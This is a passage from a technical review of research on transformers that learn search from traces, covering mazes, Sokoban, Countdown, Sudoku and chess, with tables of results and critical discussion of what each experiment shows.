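| 45 million | Solution-only | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 45 million | Search-augmented | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| 45 million | Searchformer, first round | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| 45 million | Searchformer, second round | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| 45 million | Searchformer, third round | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | Solution-only | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| 175 million | Search-augmented | 95.2 | 93.2 |
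| 757 million | Solution-only | 96.5 | 92.2 |

The largest model (757 million parameters in Lehnert and colleagues' table, 747 million in their text) was trained without traces and came close to the best Searchformer. The gap was 1.5 points, or three puzzles, which is about the size of the standard errors. The largest model also solved the most puzzles when any correct plan counted. On Sokoban, traces let a model about one-sixteenth the size do as well, but a large enough model could learn nearly the same skill from solutions alone.

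We cannot tell from these scores how the large model solves the puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues suppose that solution-only models learn direct correlations between tasks and plans, many of them unreliable, but they did not look inside the networks. The model could also look ahead internally. Writing the plan one move at a time gives it some serial computation, but it cannot take a move back, so it has to detect that a push would make the puzzle unsolvable before writing that push.

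On large mazes, however, the results were different. In *Dualformer*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a search-augmented model found optimal paths for 93.3 percent of 30-by-30 mazes, while a solution-only model of the same size found them for only 30.0 percent. A wrong turn in these mazes may not have consequences until many steps later, and a network of fixed depth should have the most trouble in such cases.

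The final Searchformer's traces were 26.8 percent shorter on average than those of A*, and Lehnert and colleagues conclude that it had discovered a more efficient way to search. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this claim questionable because A* is provably optimal, but that guarantee covers only algorithms that use the same estimate. The Sokoban estimate adds up the distances from each box to its nearest dock, so a model that had learned a better one could reach the goal after expanding fewer states. The traces may also be shorter because they leave out steps. Lehnert and colleagues checked the plan in each response and measured the length of the trace, but they did not check that the trace recorded a legal search.

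### Answering without the trace

Su and colleagues trained the same architecture on traces with parts removed, using four levels of removal. The first drops the "close" entries, and the second also drops the costs. The third also drops a random 30 percent of the "create" entries, and the fourth drops the whole trace. In the maze experiments, training used the complete trace 45 percent of the time, each of the first three levels one time in six, and no trace 5 percent of the time. They drew the level again each time an example came up, so the model could train on the same maze with several versions of its trace.

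At test time, the experimenters can set the first token of the model's response. "Create" starts a trace, while "plan" makes the model write the path immediately. If they supply neither, the model generates the first token itself, and it wrote traces more often for mazes that were larger or had more walls.

On 30-by-30 mazes, Dualformer found an optimal path 97.6 percent of the time when it wrote a trace, and its traces were just over half as long as those from the model trained on complete traces. When it wrote no trace, it found an optimal path 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.0 percent for the model trained only on solutions. Since few of its training examples gave a solution without a trace, much of this ability must have come from learning to write traces.

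One possible explanation is that the model learned to do internally the search it was trained to write out. To predict the next entry in a trace, a network has to represent walls, neighbouring cells and distances, and it could use the same representations to choose a path directly. But it could not run A* itself in a forward pass, because A* makes hundreds of choices in sequence and the maze model has only six encoder and six decoder layers. An internal search would have to work mostly in parallel, as path-merging does.

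Dualformer's advantage over the solution-only model has simpler explanations. The score counts a maze as solved if any of 64 responses is optimal, which favours a model that varies its answers. Dualformer produced about 18 different correct paths per maze, and the solution-only model fewer than two. Variety does not explain the whole advantage, because Dualformer also scored higher (0.906 against 0.500) on a measure that averages over all 64 responses and gives partial credit for longer paths. Removing different parts of a trace also turns one example into many, which may have improved Dualformer's general knowledge of mazes.

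Su and colleagues tested one alternative by training models on mixtures of complete traces and solutions alone. Dualformer outperformed all of these models, both when writing out a trace and when giving only a solution, so the partial traces had a benefit that the mixtures didn't provide. They may have taught the model to do skipped steps internally or served as extra data. The published comparisons cover only what the models wrote, so deciding between these explanations would take causal tests on the network's activations.

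Another test is evidence that the model hasn't learned a general search procedure, even when it writes a trace. A Dualformer trained on 20-by-20 mazes with 30 to 50 percent walls solved every test maze at those densities. It solved 72 percent of mazes with 60 percent walls and none with 10 or 20 percent walls, although A* works at any density. Su and colleagues suspect that the model failed on sparse mazes because their descriptions made the prompts too short for it to handle.

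### Traces from other mazes

A model that writes text resembling A* may not be running A* internally. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses a modified A* to produce training traces for number puzzles, states this caveat about its own trained model.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the connection between trace and answer. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One training set used Wilson's algorithm, which generates mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. The other used Lehnert and colleagues' method of scattering walls at random, which allows loops. The test mazes came from both generators and three others: Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search, which also avoid loops, and Drunkard's Walk, which carves out open caves.

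A validator checks each trace by reading its entries in order and keeping its own frontier and closed set. It rejects the trace if any entry is malformed, refers to a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last one closed, or closes a cell that is not in the frontier. It also rejects traces that never close the goal or that imply a different path from the one the model gives. None of the listed errors concerns which frontier cell the model expands next, so the validator appears to accept a legal search even if the model did not always choose the cell with the lowest score.

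They then made a second version of each training set by shuffling the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but received the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model wrote a legal path to the goal.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solution only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
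| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces in nearly every test. For the models trained on random walls, a second set of starting weights and a second shuffling gave similar results. When models trained on correct traces gave a right answer, they usually wrote a valid trace with it. On mazes of the kind they had trained on, 97.7 percent of the Wilson model's correct answers and 81.1 percent of the random-wall model's had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their validator on the maze models trained by Lehnert and colleagues and found many correct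 plans with invalid traces.

The largest differences in the table are hard to interpret. In mazes with loops, any legal route counted as correct, however long. In an open cave, a model might succeed by heading towards the goal and stepping around obstacles, so the lead of 95.4 to 62.1 percent comes from mazes that probably require little search. The models trained on correct traces also had more trouble finishing a well-formed trace. Across the five kinds of test maze, 31 percent of the random-wall model's responses had a malformed entry as their first error, compared with 4 percent for its swapped counterpart. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing a correct trace, which would lower accuracy even if a correct trace were useful.

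These objections are weaker for loop-free mazes, where any direct path is also the shortest. Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0 to 83.3 percent, so most of the benefit of writing a trace remained even when the trace described the wrong maze.

Models trained on correct traces also did much worse on problems harder than those they trained on. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Its accuracy was 67.8 percent on new mazes in that range, but 16.2 percent on mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among correct answers, the share with valid traces fell from 87.9 to 51.8 percent. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism.

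*Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion study, gave a model trained on Wilson mazes an easier kind of unfamiliar problem, 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space. The model solved five, and on many of the grids it kept writing until it reached its length limit. The lengths of its traces ranked familiar mazes almost exactly as A* did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was 0.02 on random-wall mazes. A general search procedure would also work on easier problems, so these models seem to have learned a form of search that works only on mazes resembling their training data.

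### Rewarding only the answer

Developers of language models often follow imitation with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning text. Valmeekam and colleagues applied one such method, GRPO, to their maze models. In GRPO, a model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Valid traces before (%) | Valid traces after (%) |
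|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are for the kind of maze each model trained on, and trace validity is the share of correct answers that have a valid trace. Every model became more accurate. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, validity fell by almost half while accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. Rewarding only the answer therefore does not repair invalid traces, and it can make valid ones less common.

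As valid traces became less common, the share of this model's responses whose first error was closing a cell not in the frontier rose from 18 to 40 percent across all test mazes. This error would occur if the model had started to skip "create" entries for cells it was still considering, or if the trace no longer corresponded to the maze. The validator cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Why an irrelevant trace might help

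A trace gives the model more computation before it has to answer. Swapping in a trace from another maze limits this benefit, because its tokens carry results about the real maze poorly from one pass to the next. The swapped trace can still provide thousands of additional positions where the network processes the real maze in parallel, which could be enough to find a path even though the visible text is useless to a reader.

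Swapped traces do not beat no trace on every task, which suggests that extra positions are not generally sufficient. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial school mathematics problems requiring up to 15 operations, where a program can check every step. On problems at that limit, models trained on correct traces scored 98.8 percent, those trained without traces 24.7 percent and those trained on swapped traces 19.9 percent. On longer problems, swapped traces were again no better than no trace, and both kinds of model scored little more than the 15 percent they would get by always answering zero.

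Valmeekam and colleagues favour a second explanation, that a trace helps because it follows a consistent pattern. They trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with varying proportions of swapped traces. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower when the two were mixed. Another possible reason for the lower accuracy is that a mixed training set gives the model fewer examples of each kind from which to learn two different tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens may work as learned additions to the prompt, which make a correct answer more likely without meaning anything to a human reader.

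Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer as evidence that wrong traces can improve performance. But its shortened traces are incomplete rather than wrong, because every remaining entry still refers to a cell that A* reached in that maze. Dualformer shows that a model can do without part of the trace, but the model may still use the rest.

The third possibility is that models do search in their traces and the validator sometimes fails to detect it. One bad entry among thousands invalidates an otherwise sound trace. Puduppully and colleagues provide a clear case of invalid traces helping models answer correctly. They shuffled the tokens in roughly the first 30 percent of the sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. Their models never wrote a valid trace, but they answered 74.9 percent of the 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as the models without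 traces. Unlike swapped traces, the shuffled ones still included the names and values from the right problem.

The kind of search in the trace can matter too. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026), language models learned to construct logical proofs from traces of either A* or Dijkstra's algorithm. On one benchmark, A* traces led to more correct and more efficient answers. On another, with a much larger search space, Dijkstra traces gave the best accuracy, and A* traces that used the exact remaining cost as their estimate did poorly. This would make sense if the models were learning to carry out the procedures, because Dijkstra's algorithm needs no estimate, while computing the exact remaining cost requires most of the work of solving the problem.

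Valmeekam and colleagues also found an advantage for correct traces when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written in English. On Wilson mazes, it scored at least 98 percent with correct traces, swapped traces or none. On depth-first mazes, it scored 99.3 percent with correct traces, 76.6 percent with swapped ones and 78.2 percent with none, and every correct answer from the version trained on correct traces had a valid trace. In open caves, however, the version trained only on solutions did better than the one trained on correct traces. They describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, but here swapped traces gave no clear benefit over training on solutions alone. The model's original training data may have included maze problems, which would explain why it did so well without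 correct traces.

These explanations can apply to different models, or to one model on different problems. The model trained on correct Wilson traces usually wrote a legal search when it answered correctly, but in 8 percent of its responses across all test mazes, the final path disagreed with the preceding search. The swapped-trace experiments changed the training data, so they show that a model can learn to answer without a relevant trace, but not whether a model that writes a correct trace uses it. Researchers could measure how often the answer depends on the search by changing an entry partway through a model's trace and checking whether the path changes to match.

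## Models trained on imperfect search and on game trees

Models trained on A* logs learn only from successful searches. For many problems, though, a search short enough to write out often fails. Several teams have trained models on records that include these failures to see whether a model can learn to search from poor examples, and perhaps search better than the programs it imitates.

In the maze work, a model could write out a trace of the wrong maze and still give a correct path. Most of these experiments also avoid that problem by using a number puzzle in which the answer is one branch of the written search, so a model that wrote out a search of some other puzzle would score zero.

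### Countdown and its search tree

Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown, a puzzle from a television game show. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a set of numbers to reach a target. One way to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. Each operation replaces two numbers with one, so four numbers always take three operations.

Four numbers form six pairs, and four operations on each pair give 24 possible first steps. Each first step leaves three numbers, which form three pairs and give 12 possible second steps. The last pair gives 4. The tree has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations. A fifth number would raise the total to 46,080.

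An ordinary program could check 1,152 sequences almost instantly. But the record of that search would be too long for the model, which could handle only 4,096 tokens. The programs that produced the training traces therefore skipped most of the tree, using one of two heuristics. The first measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target T:

h(n₁, …, nₖ) = |T − (n₁ + … + nₖ)|.

The second measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of T. Neither is a very good guide. The step 74 + 24 = 98 begins a correct solution, but it leaves 36, 44 and 98, whose sum is 160 away from 18. In the example trace for this puzzle, a breadth-first search that keeps five options at each state drops this step. It writes out 30 other operations before it finds a different solution (74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18).

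*Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) includes a short example of depth-first search, in which the task is to reach 25 from the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8.

| Numbers available | Operation tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 58, 15, 8 | 58 − 56 = 2 | 15, 8 and 2 remain |
| 15, 8, 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 15 and 16 remain |
| 15, 16 | 15 + 16 = 31 | Not 25 |
| 15, 16 | 16 − 15 = 1 | Not 25, so go back |
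| 15, 8, 2 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 8 and 30 remain |
| 8, 30 | 30 − 8 = 22 | Not 25 |
| 8, 30 | 8 + 30 = 38 | Not 25, so go back |
| 15, 8, 2 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 2 and 23 remain |
| 2, 23 | 2 + 23 = 25 | Target reached |

The training data for a model trained only on solutions would include just the first line and the last two. The full trace also includes two failed branches and the returns from them. It has no line for 15 × 16 = 240, presumably because the heuristic ruled that step out.

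### Stream of Search

Gandhi and colleagues wrote five parts of the search into the text: the current state, the goal, which state to explore next, the return to an earlier state, and the check against the target. They left the heuristics, the values of states and the pruning rule implicit. They used two heuristics, each of which gave one strategy with depth-first search and five with breadth-first search, where the number of options kept at each step ranged from one to five. This made twelve strategies in total.

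They generated 500,000 traces with these twelve strategies, and only 57 percent of the traces reached the target. They trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on these traces. They also trained a second model of the same size, for the same number of steps, on a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems.

The model trained on traces solved 51.3 percent of new problems, compared with 25.7 percent for the one trained on solutions, even though the model trained on traces had seen only about 285,000 correct solutions. It also solved 49.0 percent of problems whose targets never occurred in training.

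The model did slightly worse than the programs it imitated, but unlike them it had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of which numbers remained. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace. It jumped to a state it had not generated only about eight times in a thousand traces.

To see which strategy the model followed, Gandhi and colleagues counted the states that its search shared with each program's search and divided by the number of states in the longer of the two. The overlap was highest (0.57) with depth-first search using the sum heuristic and lowest (0.27) with the widest breadth-first search using the same heuristic. They conclude that the model does not mainly use any one strategy. But it may not have blended them into a new one, since a model that picked a different strategy for each problem, as the training data does, would also have middling averages.

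They then trained the model further on its own attempts, much as Lehnert and colleagues did with Searchformer. One method, STaR, trains the model on the successful traces it generates, and three rounds raised accuracy to 55.6 percent. The other, APA, is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct and short traces, and it reached 56.5 percent. Successful traces also became shorter, going from an average of 75 states to about 65. Some of the improvement came from better arithmetic, because APA cut errors per trace from 2.2 to 0.7.

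The most interesting claim is that the improved models solved problems that the programs behind their training data could not. They solved about 36 percent of a set of training problems that had gone unsolved when the data was generated. However, each problem's trace came from only one of the twelve strategies, so a model could solve many of these problems just by using another. The models solved about 4 percent of a harder set, which contained only problems that all twelve strategies fail on.

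That 4 percent shows that the models were not limited to copying any one of the programs. But when a program fails on a problem, its heuristic has pruned every branch that contains a solution. A model that imitates the pruning imperfectly will sometimes keep such a branch by accident. So the result is weak evidence for a better search method, and Gandhi and colleagues say only that the models may have discovered new methods.

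### Correct steps inside failed searches

A model that trains on its own successes gets no training data from problems it never solves. Moon and colleagues looked for a way to use the known solutions. When they gave such a model the first correct operation as a hint, it solved 73 percent of the training problems, and with the first two it solved 92 percent. But traces that start with the correct steps are unlike what the model would normally write, and the researchers worried that training on such improbable text would damage its ability to search.

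Their remedy was to insert correct steps into the model's own failed searches. Suppose the task is to reach 26 from 84, 2, 14 and 15, and the solution is 14 + 15 = 29, 2 × 29 = 58 and 84 − 58 = 26. The model tries starting with 84 ÷ 14 = 6 and then with 15 − 14 = 1, and both attempts fail. The procedure picks one of these first steps at random, say the second, replaces it with 14 + 15 = 29, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model fails again, the procedure inserts 2 × 29 = 58 in the same way. The model then trains on the finished trace, which contains one of its own failed branches followed by the correct steps.

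With this method and a further round of reinforcement learning, their 250-million-parameter model solved 75 percent of new problems with familiar targets and 73 percent of those with new targets. Reinforcement learning without the inserted steps reached about 65 percent, and running a round of STaR first did not improve this result. Rewarding the model whenever it explored a correct intermediate step added less than one percentage point, so the solutions were more useful as text to imitate than as a source of rewards.

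Moon, Park and Song repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*. They measured how many problems each model solved within a given number of attempts, before any reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentages of problems solved for familiar targets.

| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
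|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on search traces | 55.3 | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| Then trained on its own successes | 62.3 | 71.3 | 76.6 |
| Then trained on guided traces | 62.7 | 84.6 | 96.8 |

With one attempt, the guided model was barely ahead of the model trained on its own successes, but with 32 attempts it was ahead by 20 points. Ordinary self-training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but did not enable it to solve new problems. Training on the guided traces did enable this, by using solutions from outside the model.

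The team also tried the method on programming problems, where each search step is a whole attempt at a program. The benefit was much smaller there. With one attempt, guidance raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 9.4 to 10.5 percent on one set of problems and made no difference on another.

### Backtracking or repeated guessing

One weakness of the comparison between 51.3 and 25.7 percent is that a successful trace visited 75 states on average, while the model trained on solutions had to be right at the first attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. One model, trained on depth-first traces, generated a single long search. The other, trained only on the correct paths from those traces, generated many short answers independently, and a checker looked for a correct one.

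Long traces are expensive because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. For N answers of T tokens each, Qin and colleagues estimate the cost as

N · L · (cT + d · T(T + 1)/2),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and c the cost per token of everything except comparing tokens with each other. The last term grows with the square of the length. Eight answers of 512 tokens contain as many tokens as one trace of 4,096, but this part of their cost is only about an eighth as large.

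Repeated guessing outperformed backtracking on Countdown at every budget. The guessing model solved most problems within ten attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends that depth-first search visits. The backtracking model had learned depth-first search, including its faults, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the search did. Making it larger did not help, because it already solved close to 57 percent of problems, the share that its training traces solve. The guessing model had no such limit and improved with size.

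The result was the opposite on Sudoku, where the backtracking model beat repeated guessing and larger versions did better. Its training traces combined depth-first search with seven techniques that human players use. This method solved nearly every puzzle, even though only about 20 of the 81 cells were filled in, so the model had good examples to imitate.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games mainly to the depth of the search tree. Countdown has three steps, while these Sudoku puzzles have 50 to 60 empty cells. If a model has a fixed chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and starting again becomes wasteful. To test this, the team joined two Countdown problems so that the player had to reach an intermediate number first. The advantage of guessing shrank, and at some budgets it disappeared.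 Starting the Sudoku puzzles with ten more cells filled in likewise reduced the advantage of backtracking for their 38-million-parameter models, although the results for smaller models were unclear. Depth therefore seems to matter, but the Sudoku traces were also much more successful than the Countdown traces, which would favour backtracking too.

In the guessing condition, a program outside the network does part of the search by collecting several candidates and picking one that works. This requires a reliable checker, which exists for Countdown and Sudoku but not for many real problems.

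Qin and colleagues also trained a backtracking model on traces that leave out the last search step, so that the model had to do this step without writing it. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the model trained on complete traces, and roughly matched the guessing model. They infer that the model can plan at least one step ahead internally, and that training on complete traces makes it less likely to do so.

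The inference is reasonable for such a small step. Only two numbers remain at that point, and a network could try the four operations on them in parallel. But it could instead have learned which pairs of numbers go with which targets, which would be amortized evaluation, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. The shorter traces also did not help on every problem. Qin and colleagues' table shows 19 problems that only the old model solved, although they describe the new model as solving everything the old one did and more.

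After reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 percent of the Countdown test problems, well above the 57 percent solved in its training traces. It also no longer solved the same set of problems as depth-first search. This is better evidence of a new search strategy than Gandhi and colleagues had, though Qin and colleagues did not identify the strategy. The guessing model became much better at its first attempt, solving a little over 40 percent of problems, but it lost the variety that had made further attempts useful. The problems it now solved on the first attempt were ones it had previously solved at least once in 64 attempts. Some pretrained language models learn backtracking from reinforcement learning more easily than others, possibly because of the text they were trained on.

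### Search through unknown trees

A model that writes out a search proposes next steps, judges how promising they are, and chooses which one to follow. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the task of choosing. The model explores a hidden tree in which a few end points carry rewards. At each turn, it chooses an unvisited state from those it has been offered. The environment replies with that state's children and a noisy estimate of its value, which is the average reward that random moves from there would earn. The model learns nothing about the states it does not choose, which statisticians call bandit feedback.

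Kim and colleagues prove that transformers can carry out several standard search strategies exactly. Three layers are enough for a greedy rule that always picks the unvisited state whose parent has the highest estimate. The first layer marks which states the model has visited and which it has only been offered. The second finds the unvisited states and attaches the parent's estimate to each, and the third takes the maximum. Twelve layers are enough for the kind of rule Monte Carlo tree search uses to choose a path down from the root. The required width grows with the number of search steps. The proofs use idealized attention and feed-forward layers, and they do not show whether training would find these solutions.

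Kim and colleagues therefore trained eight-layer transformers on the records of each strategy. The models earned about the same rewards as the programs they imitated. They then gave each model and the program it imitated the same partial search and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next choice. The probabilities agreed closely for simple strategies such as the greedy rule, but differed much more for the strategies that walk down from the root, even though the rewards matched.

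Part of the reason is that the training traces gave only the state at the end of each walk from the root, so the model had to do the whole walk in one forward pass. In the theorem for these strategies, the model writes down the walk before it names the state. The trained model seems to have learned a substitute that earns similar rewards without making the same choices. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since the order in which a search visits two equally good states often doesn't matter. The models also coped with somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than they had trained on, but did worse as the searches got longer and the trees deeper.

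Pretrained language models did badly at this task. Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking unvisited states at random, and its reasoning mode did worse than random. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on records of a search through academic papers, in which the model has to get from one paper to another. Here the model did all three jobs itself, except when an outside program chose the next state.

| Model | Success rate, model chooses | Success rate, program chooses |
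|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.262 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.548 |

Fine-tuning helped just as much when the program made the choices, so most of the gain must have come from better proposals or better judgements of value, although Kim and colleagues present it as an improvement in search ability. They acknowledge that calling an outside search program may be more practical.

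### Writing out a game tree

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on text about chess, Connect Four, Hex and a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the model writes a list of legal moves with a value for each, and then the best move. For chess, the values are winning chances derived from Stockfish's evaluations. The model can also write the position that results from a given move. It did this almost perfectly on chess puzzles and was right 99.6 percent of the time on randomly generated boards.

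The team then fine-tuned the model to write a search tree before choosing a move. They call this internal search because no outside program runs it, but in the terms used here it is written search. The prompt sets the tree's depth and its breadth, the number of moves to explore from each position. The model first evaluates the moves in the current position. It takes the most promising ones, writes the position after each, evaluates the opponent's replies, and repeats until it reaches the required depth. It then carries the values back up the tree and names its move.

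The rule for carrying values back is minimax, which assumes that both players choose their best moves. Let Q₀(s, a) be the value that the model gives directly to move a in position s, expressed as the chance that the player making the move will win. After looking d moves further ahead, the value becomes

Q_d(s, a) = 1 − max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b),

where s′ is the position after move a and b ranges over the replies explored. If a move looks good at first but allows a reply that gives the opponent a 90 percent chance of winning, its value falls to 10 percent. In one of their examples, the model at first prefers a move to d6. After it has explored its three top moves one step further, it switches to a capture on g6, which is the only winning move.

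The training trees had a depth of up to three, a breadth of two to five, and values from Stockfish. The team left out the largest combination of depth and breadth because its trees were too long for the model's context. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time.

Schultz and colleagues tested trees with a breadth of up to four and a depth of up to two, and playing strength rose with the number of tokens written. This gain would be expected if the model chose its move by the values in the tree, but it doesn't prove that the model used the tree, because swapped traces also raised accuracy in the maze experiments. The g6 capture example is more direct evidence, because the model's choice changed in line with the tree's values, but it is a single case.

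The team also connected the original model to an external Monte Carlo tree search program. The program selects which line to extend, and the model supplies the new position, the legal moves and their values. The ratings below are estimates for chess, based on games against Stockfish at various strengths.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
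| With 250 simulations | 3088 |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 1,000 simulations | 3157 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |

These ratings are not directly comparable with those for written search, because the team stopped the written-search model's games once either side had a decisive advantage. They did so because the model had not learned to prefer the quickest win and sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. Still, the outside program has two practical advantages. It can keep adding positions for as long as time allows, while a written tree must fit in the model's context. A tree with a breadth of four and a depth of two contains only 20 positions after the first. The program can also concentrate on lines that turn out to be critical, whereas the prompt fixes the shape of a written tree in advance.

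Written search shows more about the model itself, because the model has to compare the lines as well as evaluate them. But in both cases, the model had most of its playing strength without search. Its direct judgements of moves, learned from Stockfish's labels, earned a rating of 2923, and 2,000 simulations per move added fewer than 300 points.

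## Models trained on engine-labelled chess positions

The chess model that wrote out game trees got most of its strength from judgements it had learned from Stockfish and could make without a tree. Ruoss and colleagues studied such judgements in isolation, using networks that answer without writing anything first, so any look-ahead would have to be internal.

### Turning engine scores into labels

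Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To convert a score of c centipawns to a win percentage, Ruoss and colleagues used a formula from Lichess:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)).

For a player ahead by the equivalent of one pawn, c is 100 and the result is 100 / (1 + 0.692) = 59.1 percent. An advantage of five pawns gives 86.3 percent.

They divided the scale from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide, which puts 59.1 percent in the 76th bin. The network gives a probability for every bin, and its estimate is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities. If the label marked only the correct bin, training would penalize a near miss as heavily as a wild guess. HL-Gauss avoids this by centring a bell curve on the true value and weighting each bin by the area under the curve within that bin. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother,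 Orbay and colleagues, 2024) uses a default width that, for a value in the middle of a bin, puts about half the weight on that bin, 23 percent on the bin to either side and 2 percent on the bins one step further out. The benefit in chess was small. In a test with small networks, one trained with HL-Gauss solved 82.0 percent of puzzles, compared with 80.8 percent for one that predicted a single number.

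The dataset, ChessBench, contained ten million games, with about 530 million different positions and 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a legal move. The team compared three kinds of label, each with its own rule for choosing a move. In the table, s is the current position, a is a legal move, and T(s, a) is the position after that move.

| Label | Input to the network | Output | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
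| Action value | s and a | Win percentage Q(s, a) | The a with the highest Q(s, a) |
| State value | s | Win percentage V(s) for the side to move | The a with the lowest V(T(s, a)) |
| Best move | s | Probability P(a given s) | The a with the highest probability |

Playing by state value is a search one move deep. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) acknowledge this about their own value-based players in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Playing by action value also compares every legal move, but the network must infer how each move changes the board. Researchers call all these systems "searchless", although only the network trained on best moves chooses a move in a single pass.

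### How well the networks play

The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers and learned to predict action values. The table shows its results in a tournament between programs and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9 |
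| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0 |

The Stockfish rated 2711 is the engine that made the labels. The Elo formula turns the gap of 412 points into an expected score for the network of

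1 / (1 + 10^(412/400)) ≈ 0.085,

or about 8.5 points from 100 games, with a draw counting as half a point. The labelling engine also played below its best, because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad. When Stockfish could divide roughly the same total time as it liked, its rating rose by 224 points, and the network's expected score against it would be about 2.5 percent.

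The network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. They offer three explanations for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network time to make mistakes. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Finally, people and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. Complete engines are rated on a different scale, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on an April 2026 list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

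Puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to playing strength. The largest transformer and Leela's policy have almost the same rating, but the transformer solves seven percent more of the puzzles. AlphaZero with search solves about as many as the transformer but is rated 171 points higher. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further on puzzles alone, it got better at tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points. A high puzzle score shows that a network often finds a decisive move where one exists, but most positions in a game have no such move.

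### What ruling out memorization leaves open

The network cannot have got these results by recalling positions from its training data. Almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in that data. Among positions from test games, 14.7 percent also occurred in training, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions did, far too few to account for a puzzle score of 95.4 percent.

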